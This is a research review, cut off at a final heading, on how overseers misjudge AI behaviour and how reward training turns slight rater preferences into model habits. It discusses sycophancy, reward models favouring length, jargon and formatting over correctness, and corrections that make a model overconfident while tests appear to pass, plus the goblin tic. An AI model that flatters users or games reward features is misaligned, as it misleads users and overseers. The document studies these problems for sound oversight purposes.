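Xiong, Stokes and colleagues (2022), in *Seeing What You Believe or Believing What You See?*, measured how much people's beliefs change their estimates of a correlation when they can see the data. Participants first practised estimating correlations from scatterplots, with feedback. They then estimated the correlation in four new plots with axes labelled only "X" and "Y". After a distracting task, they saw the same four plots with real labels, such as gun ownership and violent crime, or the number of lawyers and annual rainfall. The true correlations were 0.4 and 0.6. Participants also rated, from 1 to 7, how strongly they agreed that the two things rise together.

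With plain labels, the average estimates were close to the true values. With real labels, people tended to give higher estimates than before if they believed in the relationship and lower ones if they didn't. Xiong and colleagues put the shift at about 0.1 in each direction. Their statistical model implies a slightly smaller effect, with each extra point of belief adding about 0.025 to the estimate, or 0.15 from one end of the scale to the other.

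The result was nearly the same in an experiment where 295 people rated their beliefs at the end and in one where 300 people rated them near the beginning. In a control experiment, 153 people saw plots labelled with letters both times. Their second estimates differed from those of people who saw real labels, so the passage of time doesn't explain the shift.

An error of 0.1 matters little when the true correlation is 0.6. If the same error applied to a true correlation of 0.1, an overseer who doubted the relationship would see none, and one who believed in it would see a correlation of 0.2, twice the real value. But Xiong and colleagues did not test correlations that weak, so the error may be different there.

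### Missing a relationship that nobody expected

Billman, Bornstein and Richards (1992), in *Effects of Expectancy on Assessing Covariation in Data*, distinguished between having no opinion about a relationship and believing that there isn't one. They asked 48 students to say whether the variables in each of 12 pairs were positively related, negatively related or unrelated, or to say that they didn't know. For each pair, the students then saw two sets of data with 15 cases each. One set had a correlation of zero and the other a correlation of 0.5 or −0.5.

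For half the pairs, the students rated the strength and direction of the relationship in each set, which gave a score from −100 to 100. Those who expected a positive or negative relationship leaned that way in their ratings. They still distinguished well between the positive and negative data, as did students with no opinion. In these three groups, the average ratings of positive and negative data differed by 34 to 47 points. Among students who believed the two things were unrelated, the difference was only 14 points, because they rated everything close to zero.

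For the other pairs, the students chose which of the two sets showed the stronger relationship. Those who believed the two things were unrelated chose correctly 73% of the time. Students with no opinion were correct 57% of the time and those who expected a relationship 53%, neither reliably better than guessing. So the students who expected no relationship could detect the difference but did not express it in their ratings. Billman and colleagues conclude that beliefs probably have most of their effect late, when a person turns an impression into a number.

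Expectations can make an overseer report a bias that doesn't exist or overlook a real one. Someone who is sure that a hiring tool disfavours women may find that bias in records that don't contain it. If they are also sure that CV layout is irrelevant, they may report almost no relationship between layout and rejection, even if the tool regularly rejects two-column CVs. More scepticism doesn't solve both problems, because a firm belief that two things are unrelated is also an expectation.

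Students in this experiment gave the best ratings when they had no opinion about a pair, but having no opinion seems to be hard. When Billman and colleagues picked pairs they expected people to have no view on, the students still reported a view 59% of the time.

### When relying on an expectation is reasonable

In 1984 Alloy and Tabachnik proposed that people's judgements of covariation depend jointly on their expectations and the evidence in front of them. Billman and colleagues compared earlier studies and summarised them as showing that people are sensitive to the actual relationship only when they have no relevant belief or when their belief agrees with the data. Their own results are a little more encouraging, because students who believed a relationship was positive or negative could still tell data showing a positive relationship from data showing a negative one.

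Combining expectation with evidence is not a mistake in itself. Costello (2019), in *The Rationality of Illusory Correlation*, points out that expectations may be rational "priors", a term from Bayesian statistics for what a person has reason to believe before seeing new data. A simple formula shows how much weight they deserve. Suppose that an overseer expects an outcome to occur at a rate m, and that this expectation rests on evidence worth s earlier cases. If the outcome then occurs in K of N new cases, the combined estimate is:

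(K + s × m)/(N + s)

Suppose the overseer has checked 40 answers with citations and found 32 of them (80%) right. In a new batch of 10 such answers, 5 are right. The combined estimate is (5 + 32)/50, or 74%, closer to the old rate than the new one. If 200 of 400 new answers are right instead, the estimate falls to 53%. The expectation should count for more than the new cases when there are few of them, and for less as more arrive. If the developers have changed the model since the first check, the old cases are less relevant and should be given less weight.

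This defence doesn't cover the Chapmans' students or the people who read scatterplots, because the experimenters asked both groups what the data in front of them showed. An overseer who reports on a particular dataset has the same task. If the overseer's expectation has already influenced the report, a manager who combines the report with the same expectation counts that expectation twice. Writing down the expectation before the check would help to separate it from what the data showed. The defence also requires the expectation to rest on evidence, but studies had already contradicted many of the clinicians' signs.

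Costello applies the same reasoning to an illusory correlation that arises without any prior expectation. In a 1976 experiment by Hamilton and Gifford, participants read statements about the behaviour of people in two invented groups. Bad behaviour appeared in 8 of the 26 statements about the larger group and 4 of the 13 about the smaller one, which is 31% of each. But the participants' later choices implied shares of 34% for the larger group and 44% for the smaller one. When good behaviour was rarer, participants associated it with the smaller group instead, so a general dislike of small groups doesn't explain the result.

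Costello argues that participants were right to see a difference. They had read only a sample from each group, and an estimate for a whole group should stay closer to 50% when the sample is smaller. The rule for someone who knows nothing else is (K + 1)/(N + 2), which is the formula above with an expectation of 50% that counts as much as two cases. It gives 9/28, or 32%, for the larger group and 5/15, or 33%, for the smaller one.

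The rule justifies the direction of the participants' error but not its size, since it gives a difference of one percentage point and they showed ten. Costello also models a noisy reasoner who applies the rule, but that noise would still be an error in an audit. An auditor who compares how often a chatbot refuses users in a large group and a small one sees data with the same structure, and could conclude that the chatbot treats the groups differently when its refusal rates are equal.

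### When a third factor creates the relationship

An overseer who has no expectations and knows all four counts can compare the rates correctly and still reach the wrong conclusion. Suppose the overseer checks 200 answers from an AI assistant to find out whether citations make them more accurate.

| | Easy questions | Hard questions | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| With citations | 72 of 80 right (90%) | 6 of 20 right (30%) | 78 of 100 right (78%) |
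| Without citations | 18 of 20 right (90%) | 24 of 80 right (30%) | 42 of 100 right (42%) |
| ΔP | 0 | 0 | 0.36 |

Across all the questions, the assistant's answers with citations were right far more often than its answers without them. But among easy questions alone, or hard questions alone, answers with citations were no more accurate. Difficulty was a confounder, because the assistant gave citations mostly on easy questions, which it answered better with or without them.

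When the feature makes no difference within either group, the size of the false relationship is the product of two differences:

pooled ΔP = (share of easy questions with the feature − share without it) × (rate of right answers on easy questions − rate on hard ones)

Here 80% of the answers with citations are to easy questions, compared with 20% of those without, and 90% of the answers to easy questions are right, compared with 30% of those to hard questions. The pooled ΔP is the product of these two differences, 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. If either difference were zero, the pooled ΔP would be zero too, so a third factor creates a false relationship only if it is related to both the feature and the outcome. Collecting 20,000 answers in the same way would give the same 0.36 and make it look more certain.

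A reader who can't tell how hard a question was can still use the pooled figures, and treat a citation as a sign that the answer is probably right. But if difficulty explains the whole difference in accuracy, rewarding the assistant for adding citations would not make its answers more accurate.

Splitting the data by every available factor can also mislead. Suppose that requiring citations made the assistant check its facts, which improved its answers. An overseer who compared only answers with the same amount of checking would miss this benefit of citations. The overseer needs some knowledge of what causes what to choose the right groups, and can't get it from the counts alone.

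Expectations make the problem worse. An overseer who already believes that citations help will take 78% against 42% as confirmation and have little reason to ask about difficulty.

### Whether people take a second cause into account

To condition on a second cause is to compare only cases in which that cause is the same, as the table does for easy and hard questions. Psychologists have tested whether people do this without instruction. In three experiments published in 2001, university students judged whether a blue liquid helped plants to flower. Some of the plants stood in pots with a star on them. Most students learned that the star was part of a mechanism that released chemicals into the soil. One group saw results with these proportions:

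| | Star pot | Plain pot | All pots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue liquid | 20 of 30 flowered (67%) | 0 of 10 flowered (0%) | 20 of 40 flowered (50%) |
| No liquid | 8 of 10 flowered (80%) | 4 of 30 flowered (13%) | 12 of 40 flowered (30%) |
| ΔP | −0.13 | −0.13 | 0.20 |

The liquid seems to help when all the pots are counted together, but plants given the liquid flowered less often in both kinds of pot. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. The students rated the liquid from −100 (strongly prevents flowering) to 100 (strongly promotes it). A student who compared plants within each kind of pot would answer about −13, while one who ignored the kind of pot would answer about 20.

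In the first experiment, students saw the results in a summary and gave the liquid an average rating of −8.6. A comparison group saw the same overall totals, but in their data the liquid was equally common in both kinds of pot and helped in each. This group's average rating was 29.9. In the second experiment, students saw the plants one at a time and predicted whether each would flower before seeing the result. The average ratings were −8.0 and, in the comparison group, 20.6, so people could take the kind of pot into account even without a summary.

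A third group in the first experiment saw separate totals for the liquid and for the pots, but not for the combinations of the two. These students gave the liquid an average of 21.9, about the same as the comparison group did, but they were less confident. One in three asked for the missing combinations, so at least some people know what information they need.

The third experiment varied what students knew about the pots, and all of them saw the plants from the table one at a time. Those who knew about the mechanism gave the liquid an average rating of −12.5. Those who knew only that some pots had stars gave it 8.7, and those whose instructions didn't mention the stars gave it 22.4. In the last group, 12 of the 20 students said afterwards that they had noticed a connection between the stars and flowering. They gave the liquid a lower average rating (17.7) than the 8 who had not (29.4), but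 most of them still seem to have conditioned on the pots only partly, if at all.

So people can often condition on a second cause when they know what it is and how it works. These experiments made that fairly easy, because there was only one other cause to consider, every picture showed whether it was present, and making predictions may have helped students learn the pattern. Waldmann and Hagmayer found in 1995 that people were more likely to take the type of plant into account if they got a hint that it mattered or if the cases were grouped by type. Divided attention can stop people from conditioning on the other cause even when they know about it.

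An overseer who reads answers with and without citations has nothing like the stars to mark which questions are easy or hard, and difficulty is only one of many possible confounders, along with subject, length and the wording of the request. The overseer is closer to the position of the students who heard nothing about the stars, or of someone who looks through training photographs without knowing that race and emotion are confounded in them. The students who heard nothing about the stars were not clearly less confident in their ratings of the liquid. Their confidence averaged 5.7 on a scale from 0 to 10, compared with 6.6 among students who knew the mechanism, a difference that could be due to chance.

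## How slight preferences in human feedback become habits of a model

A preference can be too slight for one rater to detect in 50 comparisons, and training can still turn it into a habit that appears in most of a model's responses.

### From a 55% preference to most responses

Suppose that raters compare pairs of equally good responses in which only one has a friendly opening line, and choose that one 55% of the time. A reward model that fits these choices with the Bradley–Terry formula has to give the line a weight w for which σ(w) = 0.55. That weight is the logarithm of the odds:

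w = ln(0.55/0.45) ≈ 0.20

The next stage, which trains the language model towards high scores, usually includes a penalty for departing from the starting model. The strength of the penalty is called β ("beta"). Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, give the standard formula for the model that best balances score against penalty. For each prompt, the probability of a response is proportional to:

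(its probability under the starting model) × exp(score/β)

When two responses differ only in whether they have the opening line, the one with the line scores 0.20 higher, so training multiplies its odds by exp(0.20/β). When β is 0.1, this factor is about 7.4. If 10% of the starting model's responses had the line, its odds were 1 to 9, or about 0.11. Training raises the odds to about 0.82, so about 45% of responses now have the line.

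| Penalty β | Share after training, if raters choose the line 51% of the time | Share after training, if raters choose the line 55% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 12% |
| 0.1 | 14% | 45% |
| 0.05 | 20% | 86% |
| 0.02 | 45% | over 99% |

The growth comes entirely from the last stage, because the reward model in this example reproduces the raters' 55% exactly. The factor equals (0.55/0.45) to the power 1/β, so with a β of 0.1 it is the raters' odds of 11 to 9 raised to the tenth power.

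Even a 51% preference can double the line's share when β is 0.05. Distinguishing a 51% preference from chance by two standard deviations takes about 10,000 comparisons.

The effect of β depends on the scale of the scores. Doubling every score has the same effect as halving β, so two reward models that rank all responses identically can still produce different habits in a model.

### What the calculation assumes

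This simplified model assumes that the reward model has enough data to fit the raters' choices exactly, and that training reaches the best possible balance of score and penalty. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026), a mathematical study of why trained models agree too readily with users, makes the same two assumptions and notes that real systems meet them only approximately.

The calculation also assumes that the line can be added or removed without changing anything else, but features of real responses tend to occur together. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) summarises the sycophancy study's general result, which is that the direction of the drift depends on the covariance between agreeableness and score in the starting model's responses. If the agreeable responses tend to score higher than the others, for whatever reason, training makes the model more agreeable. A feature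 can therefore spread because it accompanies something that raters like.

In *BA-DPO*, Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026) tested how far such preferences grow in practice. They used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which rests on the same formula but trains the language model on the recorded choices without a separate reward model. In one experiment, they ended each response with a signature and simulated 60 annotators with known biases. If the responses were equally good, the average annotator would choose a woman's name over a man's about 73% of the time (odds of less than 3 to 1). Before training, the model signed with women's names half the time. Afterwards it did so 96% of the time (odds of about 27 to 1).

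A third of the annotators leaned the opposite way from the rest on a second feature, whether the name was typical of black or white Americans. The trained model still used the majority's preferred name 99% of the time.

The results were less regular with real people. Ferrara and colleagues also trained models on 30,847 judgements by 227 annotators, who favoured longer responses and Markdown formatting about equally. Training made a small model's answers a third longer on average, but the share with Markdown rose only from 58% to 62%, which was within the variation between training runs. The formula shows how a slight preference can grow, but it poorly predicts how much a particular preference will grow.

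### How far reward models depart from people

Real reward models can also add their own errors. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* measured this for five features: length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. For each feature, the researchers took an ordinary response to each of 100 questions. A language model rewrote the response to exaggerate the feature, for example by adding jargon, and then rewrote the result to remove the feature. The researchers compared the two rewritten versions, which differed mainly in that feature, so that any side effects of rewriting would be present in both.

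Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided. Four reward models scored the same pairs, and three commercial language models judged them. The models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs, averaged over the five features. For jargon and vagueness, the reward models disagreed with people more than half the time. The commercial models chose the sycophantic response about 75–85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people.

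The researchers then looked for the source of these preferences in 2,500 comparisons from the reward models' training data. When only one response used jargon, people chose it 54.4% of the time, almost the same as the preference for the friendly opening line. When only one response was a list, they chose it 65.5% of the time.

People liked jargon less in the specially made pairs than in the training data, so an exaggerated version of a slight human taste for jargon may not fully explain the reward models' preference. The researchers suggest that a feature stands out more when nothing else differs. In the training data, jargon may have accompanied other qualities that people liked, and the reward models may have learned to reward the jargon itself. The rewritten responses were also extreme, with one describing exercise as facilitating "hemodynamic homeostasis". A small weight learned from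 milder examples could add up to a large bonus for text like that.

Length shows a similar pattern. *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) cites earlier findings that people chose the longer response 56–63% of the time across open preference datasets, and that this became a strong correlation between length and score in reward models. Wang and colleagues trained a reward model on the same preference data as the reward models in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, then tested it on pairs of correct and incorrect answers whose styles they varied. It picked the correct answer 88% of the time when that answer was longer or more heavily formatted, 71% of the time when the styles matched, and only 42% of the time, which is below chance, when the incorrect answer was longer or more heavily formatted.

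### When a preference for length is partly right

One could reply that longer answers are often better, so a reward model that favours them has learned something true. The evidence on lists partly supports this. The reward models chose the list in most of the specially made pairs, but so did people, and the two disagreed on only about 15% of the pairs.

Efforts to remove the preference for length have also gone too far. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics problems with three answers each: a concise correct one, a wordy correct one and an incorrect one about as long as the concise one. An older reward model favoured wordiness. Several newer ones, whose developers had curated the training data to remove that preference, were more likely to score an incorrect answer above a correct one if the correct one was wordy.

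Votes alone can't show how much of a preference is deserved, as Zilinskas and colleagues found with formatting. Ferrara and colleagues prove more generally that preference data can show how biased each annotator is relative to the others, but not how biased they are as a group. Developers therefore have to decide how long the model's responses should be, or get judgements from people they have independent reason to trust.

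The reply is a good argument that length has some value, but it doesn't justify the growth. Suppose lists are better for 55% of questions and prose is better for the rest. The ideal model would use lists only for that 55%. A reward model that can't tell the two kinds of question apart would give lists a weight of 0.20 on every question, and training with a β of 0.05 would raise the share of responses with lists from 10% to 86%. Many users would then get a list where prose was better, even though the raters had made no mistake.

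A preference for longer answers can go wrong in the same way. Raters who compare answers of 100 and 200 words may be right to choose the longer one. But if the reward model has learned a fixed bonus per word, it adds as much reward for going from 1,000 words to 1,100 as for going from 100 to 200.

### Correcting one feature can strengthen another

Lamparth and colleagues argue that correcting for an unwanted feature by subtracting it from the score can shift the problem to other features. They call this reward bias substitution. Features such as length, confidence and flattery are correlated with one another, and each carries some information about quality. If a penalty makes one of them less rewarding, training can still raise the score through the others.

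They showed this by training a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, with a penalty for each token (a word or piece of a word) in its answers. They compared three penalty strengths, one of which was zero, and repeated each training run four times.

| | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average confidence the model stated (0 to 1) | 0.80 | 0.84 |
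| How well stated confidence separated right from wrong answers (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Correct answers to open-ended trivia questions | 56% | 41% |

The penalty shortened the answers, but it also made the model more confident and less accurate on trivia questions. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change, so a developer who tested only those would have thought the training had succeeded. Training without the penalty left confidence and trivia accuracy at their starting levels, which shows that the penalty caused the changes.

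A likely reason is that hedges such as "I'm not entirely sure" make answers longer, and reward models already score hedged answers lower. Fein and colleagues found that reward models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6% when the correct answer included such a phrase. Some of the lost accuracy may simply be because shorter answers leave less room for reasoning.

Ferrara and colleagues saw a similar shift from length to formatting. A published correction for length, used at its recommended strength, cut a small model's answers to 138 tokens, less than half their original length. The share of Markdown in them rose to 70%, higher than with no correction.

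These shifts are easy to miss because developers usually test a corrected reward model on a fixed set of responses. The correction may completely remove the link between length and score on that set. But a model trained with the corrected scores writes different responses, and their scores may depend on confidence or formatting instead. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no test on a fixed set can always distinguish a successful correction from a substitution or an overcorrection, even if the testers know the true quality of every response in the set. They recommend training a model with the corrected scores, then measuring the quality of its responses and at least their length, confidence and sycophancy. They surveyed 30 published works on corrections, and none reported enough to show that a bias had been removed rather than replaced by another. The test they recommend can still miss biases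 in features that nobody thought to measure.

### Training on ties

A different remedy is to change the training data. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* added comparisons in which the response people had chosen beat a version of the rejected response rewritten to contain the unwanted feature. This cut the reward models' disagreement with people by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon. But disagreement rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for sycophancy, because the new examples made the reward models favor those features less than people do. Developers also have to know which features to target.

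Wang and colleagues instead changed how much weight each existing comparison had in training, based on its calculated effect on the reward model's errors. Accuracy rose by 14.2 points when style favoured the incorrect answer and fell by 14.0 points when style favoured the correct one, so overall accuracy stayed about the same.

*Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization* (Moya, Semendinger and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method that needs less insight into what is wrong. Developers collect ties, which are pairs of equally good responses that differ in other ways. They label one response in each pair the winner by coin toss, then add the pairs to the ordinary training data.

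When two responses are equally good, labels chosen at random teach the model that the other differences between them don't matter. If a friendly opening line has a weight of 1, the model predicts that the response with the line will win 73% of these ties. It wins only half of them, so training lowers the weight. If the weight were −1, training would raise it. Ties stop changing the weight once it reaches zero, so they can't by themselves make the model averse to a feature. They also don't change the weight on quality, because the responses are equally good.

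In the earlier example, suppose developers add one such tie for every rated pair. The line then wins 52.5% of the time instead of 55%, which halves its weight to 0.10. With a β of 0.05, the line appears in 45% of responses instead of 86%.

Moya and colleagues analyse a simplified linear model of preference training and identify two ways an irrelevant feature can gain weight. The feature may appear more often in winning responses than in losing ones, or it may correlate with real quality, in which case it receives some of the weight that belongs to quality. More data of the same kind doesn't help, because it contains the same relationships. In an experiment with a small neural network, accuracy on pairs where the irrelevant features pointed to the wrong response stayed near 25% as the training data grew from 2,000 to 128,000 comparisons. When a quarter of the training data were ties, accuracy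 rose to about 70%.

They also trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, to recommend one of two hotels. Price, distance and rating determined which hotel was better. In the training data, irrelevant details such as lobby size correlated almost perfectly with quality. They then tested the model on hotels where those details were still correlated with quality, unrelated to it, or inversely correlated with it.

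| Irrelevant details in the test | Accuracy, ordinary training | Accuracy, with ties added |
|---|---|---|
| Go with quality, as in training | 92% | 92% |
| Unrelated to quality | 74% | 83% |
| Point to the worse hotel | 64% | 87% |

The ties in the last column differed greatly in the irrelevant details. Ties with smaller differences raised the lowest figure only to 77%, according to the researchers' post about the work, *tie training can make dpo rlhf trained ais generalize better*. Both sets had the same number of ties, so the extra data can't explain the whole improvement.

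The choice of ties matters even more when developers can use only a few. In a follow-up, *Selective Tie Learning*, Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026) first trained a model on ordinary comparisons and then picked the ties on which its scores for the two responses differed most. With 500 ties chosen this way, accuracy on hotels with misleading details was 92.1%, compared with 74.6% for 500 ties picked at random. In a second task, with safe and unsafe responses containing misleading numbers of emoji, accuracy was 68.4% with the chosen ties and 59.3% with random ones.

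The main advantage for overseers is that nobody has to name the features. If the ties differ in many ways, training shrinks the weight on all those differences, including ones that no rater or developer has noticed. The post suggests letting raters mark two responses as equally good. The researchers have the impression that some companies already do this but leave the tied pairs out of training. Instead of labelling ties at random, *Style-Debiased DPO* (2026) labels every tie against the known bias to cancel it. Random labels need fewer assumptions but don't remove the bias already in the ordinary comparisons.

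Someone still has to judge whether two responses are equally good, and a biased rater may get this wrong. If a rater who overrates lists marks a mediocre list as equal to a good paragraph, training on that pair teaches the model that a list format makes up for lower quality. A commenter on the post worried that careful judges may share many of the errors of hasty ones. The researchers agreed that ties can't make a model better than the best judgement available, but replied that ties can still reduce its reliance on features that mislead only hasty judges. The published tests all used invented or partly controlled data, and the follow-up doesn't settle how to construct reliable ties for real conversations.

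### The goblin case

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces an odd habit of mentioning goblins through several generations of a widely used model. The habit began with a reward for a style of writing, and OpenAI reported no sign that raters particularly liked goblins. The case therefore illustrates how a reward produces a habit, rather than how human preferences create the reward.

After the release of GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was too familiar in conversation, and OpenAI began to investigate its verbal tics. A safety researcher had come across a few mentions of "goblins" and "gremlins" and asked the team to check those words too. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the release, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. These increases didn't seem especially alarming at the time.

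Staff and users noticed a bigger increase in mentions of "goblin" with GPT-5.4. OpenAI found that the word was concentrated among users who had selected a "Nerdy" personality, whose instructions called for playful language. This personality produced 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin". On average, responses with the personality therefore contained nearly 80 times as many mentions as responses without it.

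The instructions explained only part of this, so the team examined the training. They compared responses that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with responses to the same task that didn't. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality tended to score the responses with those words higher in 76.2% of the datasets they audited.

Training had applied this reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present, but mentions of the words rose by nearly the same proportion without the instructions as with them. OpenAI concluded that the habit had spread from one setting to the other. Both rises could also have had a common cause, such as a second reward that favoured the words everywhere. But the habit could plausibly have spread through later training, because developers reuse some of a model's responses as training examples, and OpenAI found many responses with "goblin" and "gremlin" among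 the examples for GPT-5.5.

OpenAI withdrew the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. When employees tested it in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, they noticed the goblins immediately, and the company added an instruction to suppress them.

Without help, people noticed the excessive familiarity, the first few goblins, the larger increase and the return of the habit in Codex. "Goblin" is a rare word in most conversations, so each appearance stood out. A preference for lists or for slightly longer answers would have been harder to spot, because those features are common in good answers from any model. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026), a review of such habits, recommends observing an expression repeatedly in comparable contexts and comparing how often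 the model uses it with how often people do in similar writing.

It took counting to discover the size of the first increase, its concentration in one personality, the bias in the reward and the matching rise elsewhere. A search of the training examples for GPT-5.5 found other tics, namely raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, but most uses of "frog" were legitimate.

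## Whether people notice bias in training data and in AI advice

Users noticed ChatGPT's mentions of goblins because the word is rare. But in a skewed dataset or a biased series of recommendations, every item can look ordinary, because the bias is only in how often things occur together. Researchers have tested whether people notice such patterns in a system's training data and in advice they receive from it one case at a time.

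### Faces that linked race with emotion

In *Racial Bias in AI Training Data* (*Media Psychology*, 2025), Cheng Chen, Eunchae Jang and S. Shyam Sundar asked whether laypeople realise that skewed training data can make an AI system favour some races over others. They built 12 versions of a prototype that recognises emotions from facial expressions and ran three online experiments with 769 participants in total.

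*Most users cannot identify AI bias, even in training data*, a news article from Sundar's university, Penn State, describes the three experiments. In the first, the happy faces in the training data were mostly white and the sad faces mostly Black. The second tested what happens when a group is missing, for example when all the faces are white. The third combined both kinds of skew with their opposites, and for this one the researchers recruited equal numbers of Black and white participants. In each experiment, they asked participants whether the system treated every racial group equally.

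The five conditions of the third experiment gave participants different things to notice. Here ΔP is the share of white faces labelled happy minus the share of Black faces labelled happy.

| Training faces | White faces labelled happy | Black faces labelled happy | ΔP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happy white, sad Black | 100% | 0% | 1 |
| Happy Black, sad white | 0% | 100% | −1 |
| All white | some | no Black faces | undefined |
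| All Black | no white faces | some | undefined |
| Race and emotion unrelated | same share | same share | 0 |

The values of 1 and −1 assume that the split was complete. The paper's abstract describes a condition in which all the unhappy faces were Black, but Penn State's article uses "mostly" in one place and "exclusively" in another to describe the skew. A complete split is the strongest possible relationship, so weakness can't explain why any participants missed it. The sets with only one race contain no relationship between race and emotion, so participants had to notice that other races were missing to find fault with them.

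Most participants in all three experiments reported no bias. In the third, Black participants were more likely than white participants to report it, often only when the unhappy faces were Black. The set with unhappy white faces linked race and emotion just as strongly, so the strength of the relationship doesn't explain this result. The negative portrayal may have drawn Black participants' attention to the pattern, or they may have seen the pattern in both sets and considered only one unfair.

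Participants mostly began to report bias when they saw the system perform unequally, for example when it classified white people's expressions well and Black people's badly. Chen told Penn State that people who see such results ignore the training data and judge by the outcome. A skewed training set is harder to notice than a misclassified face because every face in the set is labelled correctly. An overseer who relies on performance may therefore approve a badly skewed dataset if the system does well in a short demonstration.

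### Seeing a skew without calling it unfair

Participants who looked only at the training faces had to notice that race was correlated with emotion, realise that the system would learn this link, and consider the result unequal treatment before they would answer the question about equal treatment by saying the system was biased. Someone who failed at any of these steps could give the same answer as a person who had noticed nothing. Sundar believes that people "failed to recognize that race and emotion were confounded", which is a failure at the first step. The answers are consistent with that, but also with failures at the later steps.

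Kingsley, Zhi and colleagues (2024), in *Investigating What Factors Influence Users' Rating of Harmful Algorithmic Bias and Discrimination*, provide evidence that some people do stop later. They showed 2,179 people in the United States sets of image search results that earlier work had identified as biased. One search for "CEO" had returned only white men, and one for "weddings" had returned only heterosexual couples. Participants rated each set on a seven-point scale from "totally unharmful bias" to "totally harmful bias" and explained their ratings.

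The researchers analysed 324 of the explanations, 108 each from people who rated the results harmful, unharmful or in between. In the middle group, 36 people noticed that minorities were poorly represented but weren't sure that this did any harm. Another 14 noticed a lack of diversity but didn't know how much diversity would be enough. Among those who rated the results unharmful, 10 thought the images reflected society as it is, and 47 judged the search on technical grounds, such as whether the images matched the search term. Another 31 thought the results were diverse enough, often because they had looked at race and overlooked gender or sexual orientation.

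Only the last group clearly includes people who missed a pattern. The counts don't show how common each reason is among people in general, because the researchers picked equal numbers from the three groups. The scale also mentioned bias, which may have prompted people to look for it. Still, a question about fair treatment would probably have grouped many people who saw the skew with those who didn't.

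Kingsley and colleagues' results on race differ from those of Chen, Jang and Sundar. When searches returned only white babies or only white male CEOs, 62.9% of participants from marginalised races rated the results harmful, compared with 66.2% of the others. The researchers found no reliable difference after controlling for other characteristics. Gender did matter, with 74.5% of participants from marginalised genders rating the same results harmful, compared with 56.0% of the others. The two studies may differ on race because the searches left people out, while the training faces that Black participants objected to showed Black people as unhappy.

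A better test of noticing would ask participants how many of the happy faces were white, or which of two new faces the system was more likely to misclassify. People who answer correctly have learned the pattern, whether or not they think it is unfair. Similarly, in Well and colleagues' experiment, students who judged the relationship between commuting distance and work efficiency showed more knowledge of it in their predictions than in their ratings.

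### Three reasons for repeating a system's bias

An overseer who reviews AI advice usually sees one case and one recommendation at a time. If the overseer's final decisions have the same bias as the advice, the overseer may have missed the pattern, noticed it but deferred to the system anyway, or had the same bias from the start.

A comparison group without AI help shows what bias people already have. It is harder to distinguish people who don't see a pattern in the AI's advice from people who see it and defer to the AI anyway. Researchers can ask participants what they noticed, or tell them about the bias beforehand and see whether it still affects their judgments. But someone can notice that a system makes mistakes without noticing which kinds of cases it gets wrong.

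### Errors that continued after the advice stopped

Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, used a task in which prejudice could play no part. Participants saw images of tissue made up of 2,500 dark and light cells and decided whether the patient had an invented disease. For half of them, more dark cells than light meant disease, and for the other half, more light cells than dark did. This description uses the first version.

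In the first experiment, 169 students classified 60 samples. About half saw a recommendation for each sample from a supposed AI system. The recommendations were right for 50 samples and wrong for the 10 samples with 40% dark cells, which were labelled as diseased although most of their cells were light. Students with AI advice misclassified an average of 2.21 of these 10 samples, compared with 0.69 for students without it, a difference of 0.59 standard deviations.

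Two online experiments, with 199 and 197 participants, then tested what happened when people gained or lost the advice partway through. The table shows what share of the samples with 40% dark cells each group misclassified.

| Group | First phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 2: with AI, then alone | 35% | 18% |
| Experiment 2: alone throughout | 6% | 5% |
| Experiment 3: with AI, then alone | 37% | 33% |
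| Experiment 3: alone, then with AI | 7% | 37% |

People working alone rarely made the error, so participants hadn't shared the bias beforehand. Practising alone first gave no visible protection from the bad advice, although Vicente and Matute had expected it to. Participants also differed widely. In the second experiment, the standard deviation of the assisted group's error rate was 39 percentage points, which was more than the average, so some participants must have followed the wrong advice most of the time while others hardly followed it.

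In the second experiment, 58% of the assisted group said afterwards that they had detected errors in the AI's advice. Those who made more errors tended to think the system was more accurate (a correlation of 0.61), which suggests that many of them hadn't noticed its mistakes. In the third experiment, 80.7% said they had detected errors, and the correlation was close to zero. Some of these people apparently knew that the system was fallible and followed it anyway. But the question was about errors in general, so someone who remembered two odd recommendations would say yes without knowing that the system failed on one particular kind of sample.

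Deference can't directly explain the errors participants made once they no longer had advice to follow. Vicente and Matute suggest that people may have needed time to go back to examining samples carefully, or that they may have learned a new rule from the advice. Two results favour the second explanation. Participants who had lost the advice misclassified only 1–2% of samples with 60% dark cells, which were about as hard to classify as those with 40%, so they weren't simply careless. They also leaned towards the system's error on new samples with equal numbers of dark and light cells, which had no right answer. In the second experiment they classified an average of 2.91 of 5 such samples that way, compared with 2.15 in the group that had always worked alone, a difference of 0.37 standard deviations. In the third they classified 3.72 that way, compared with 2.65 among people who hadn't yet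 seen any advice, a difference of 0.61 standard deviations.

The experiments show that a person can pick up a bias from a system, which complicates any later comparison between the system's decisions and the overseer's own. They don't show how long the bias lasts, because the second phase came directly after the first.

### Hiring recommendations that favoured one race

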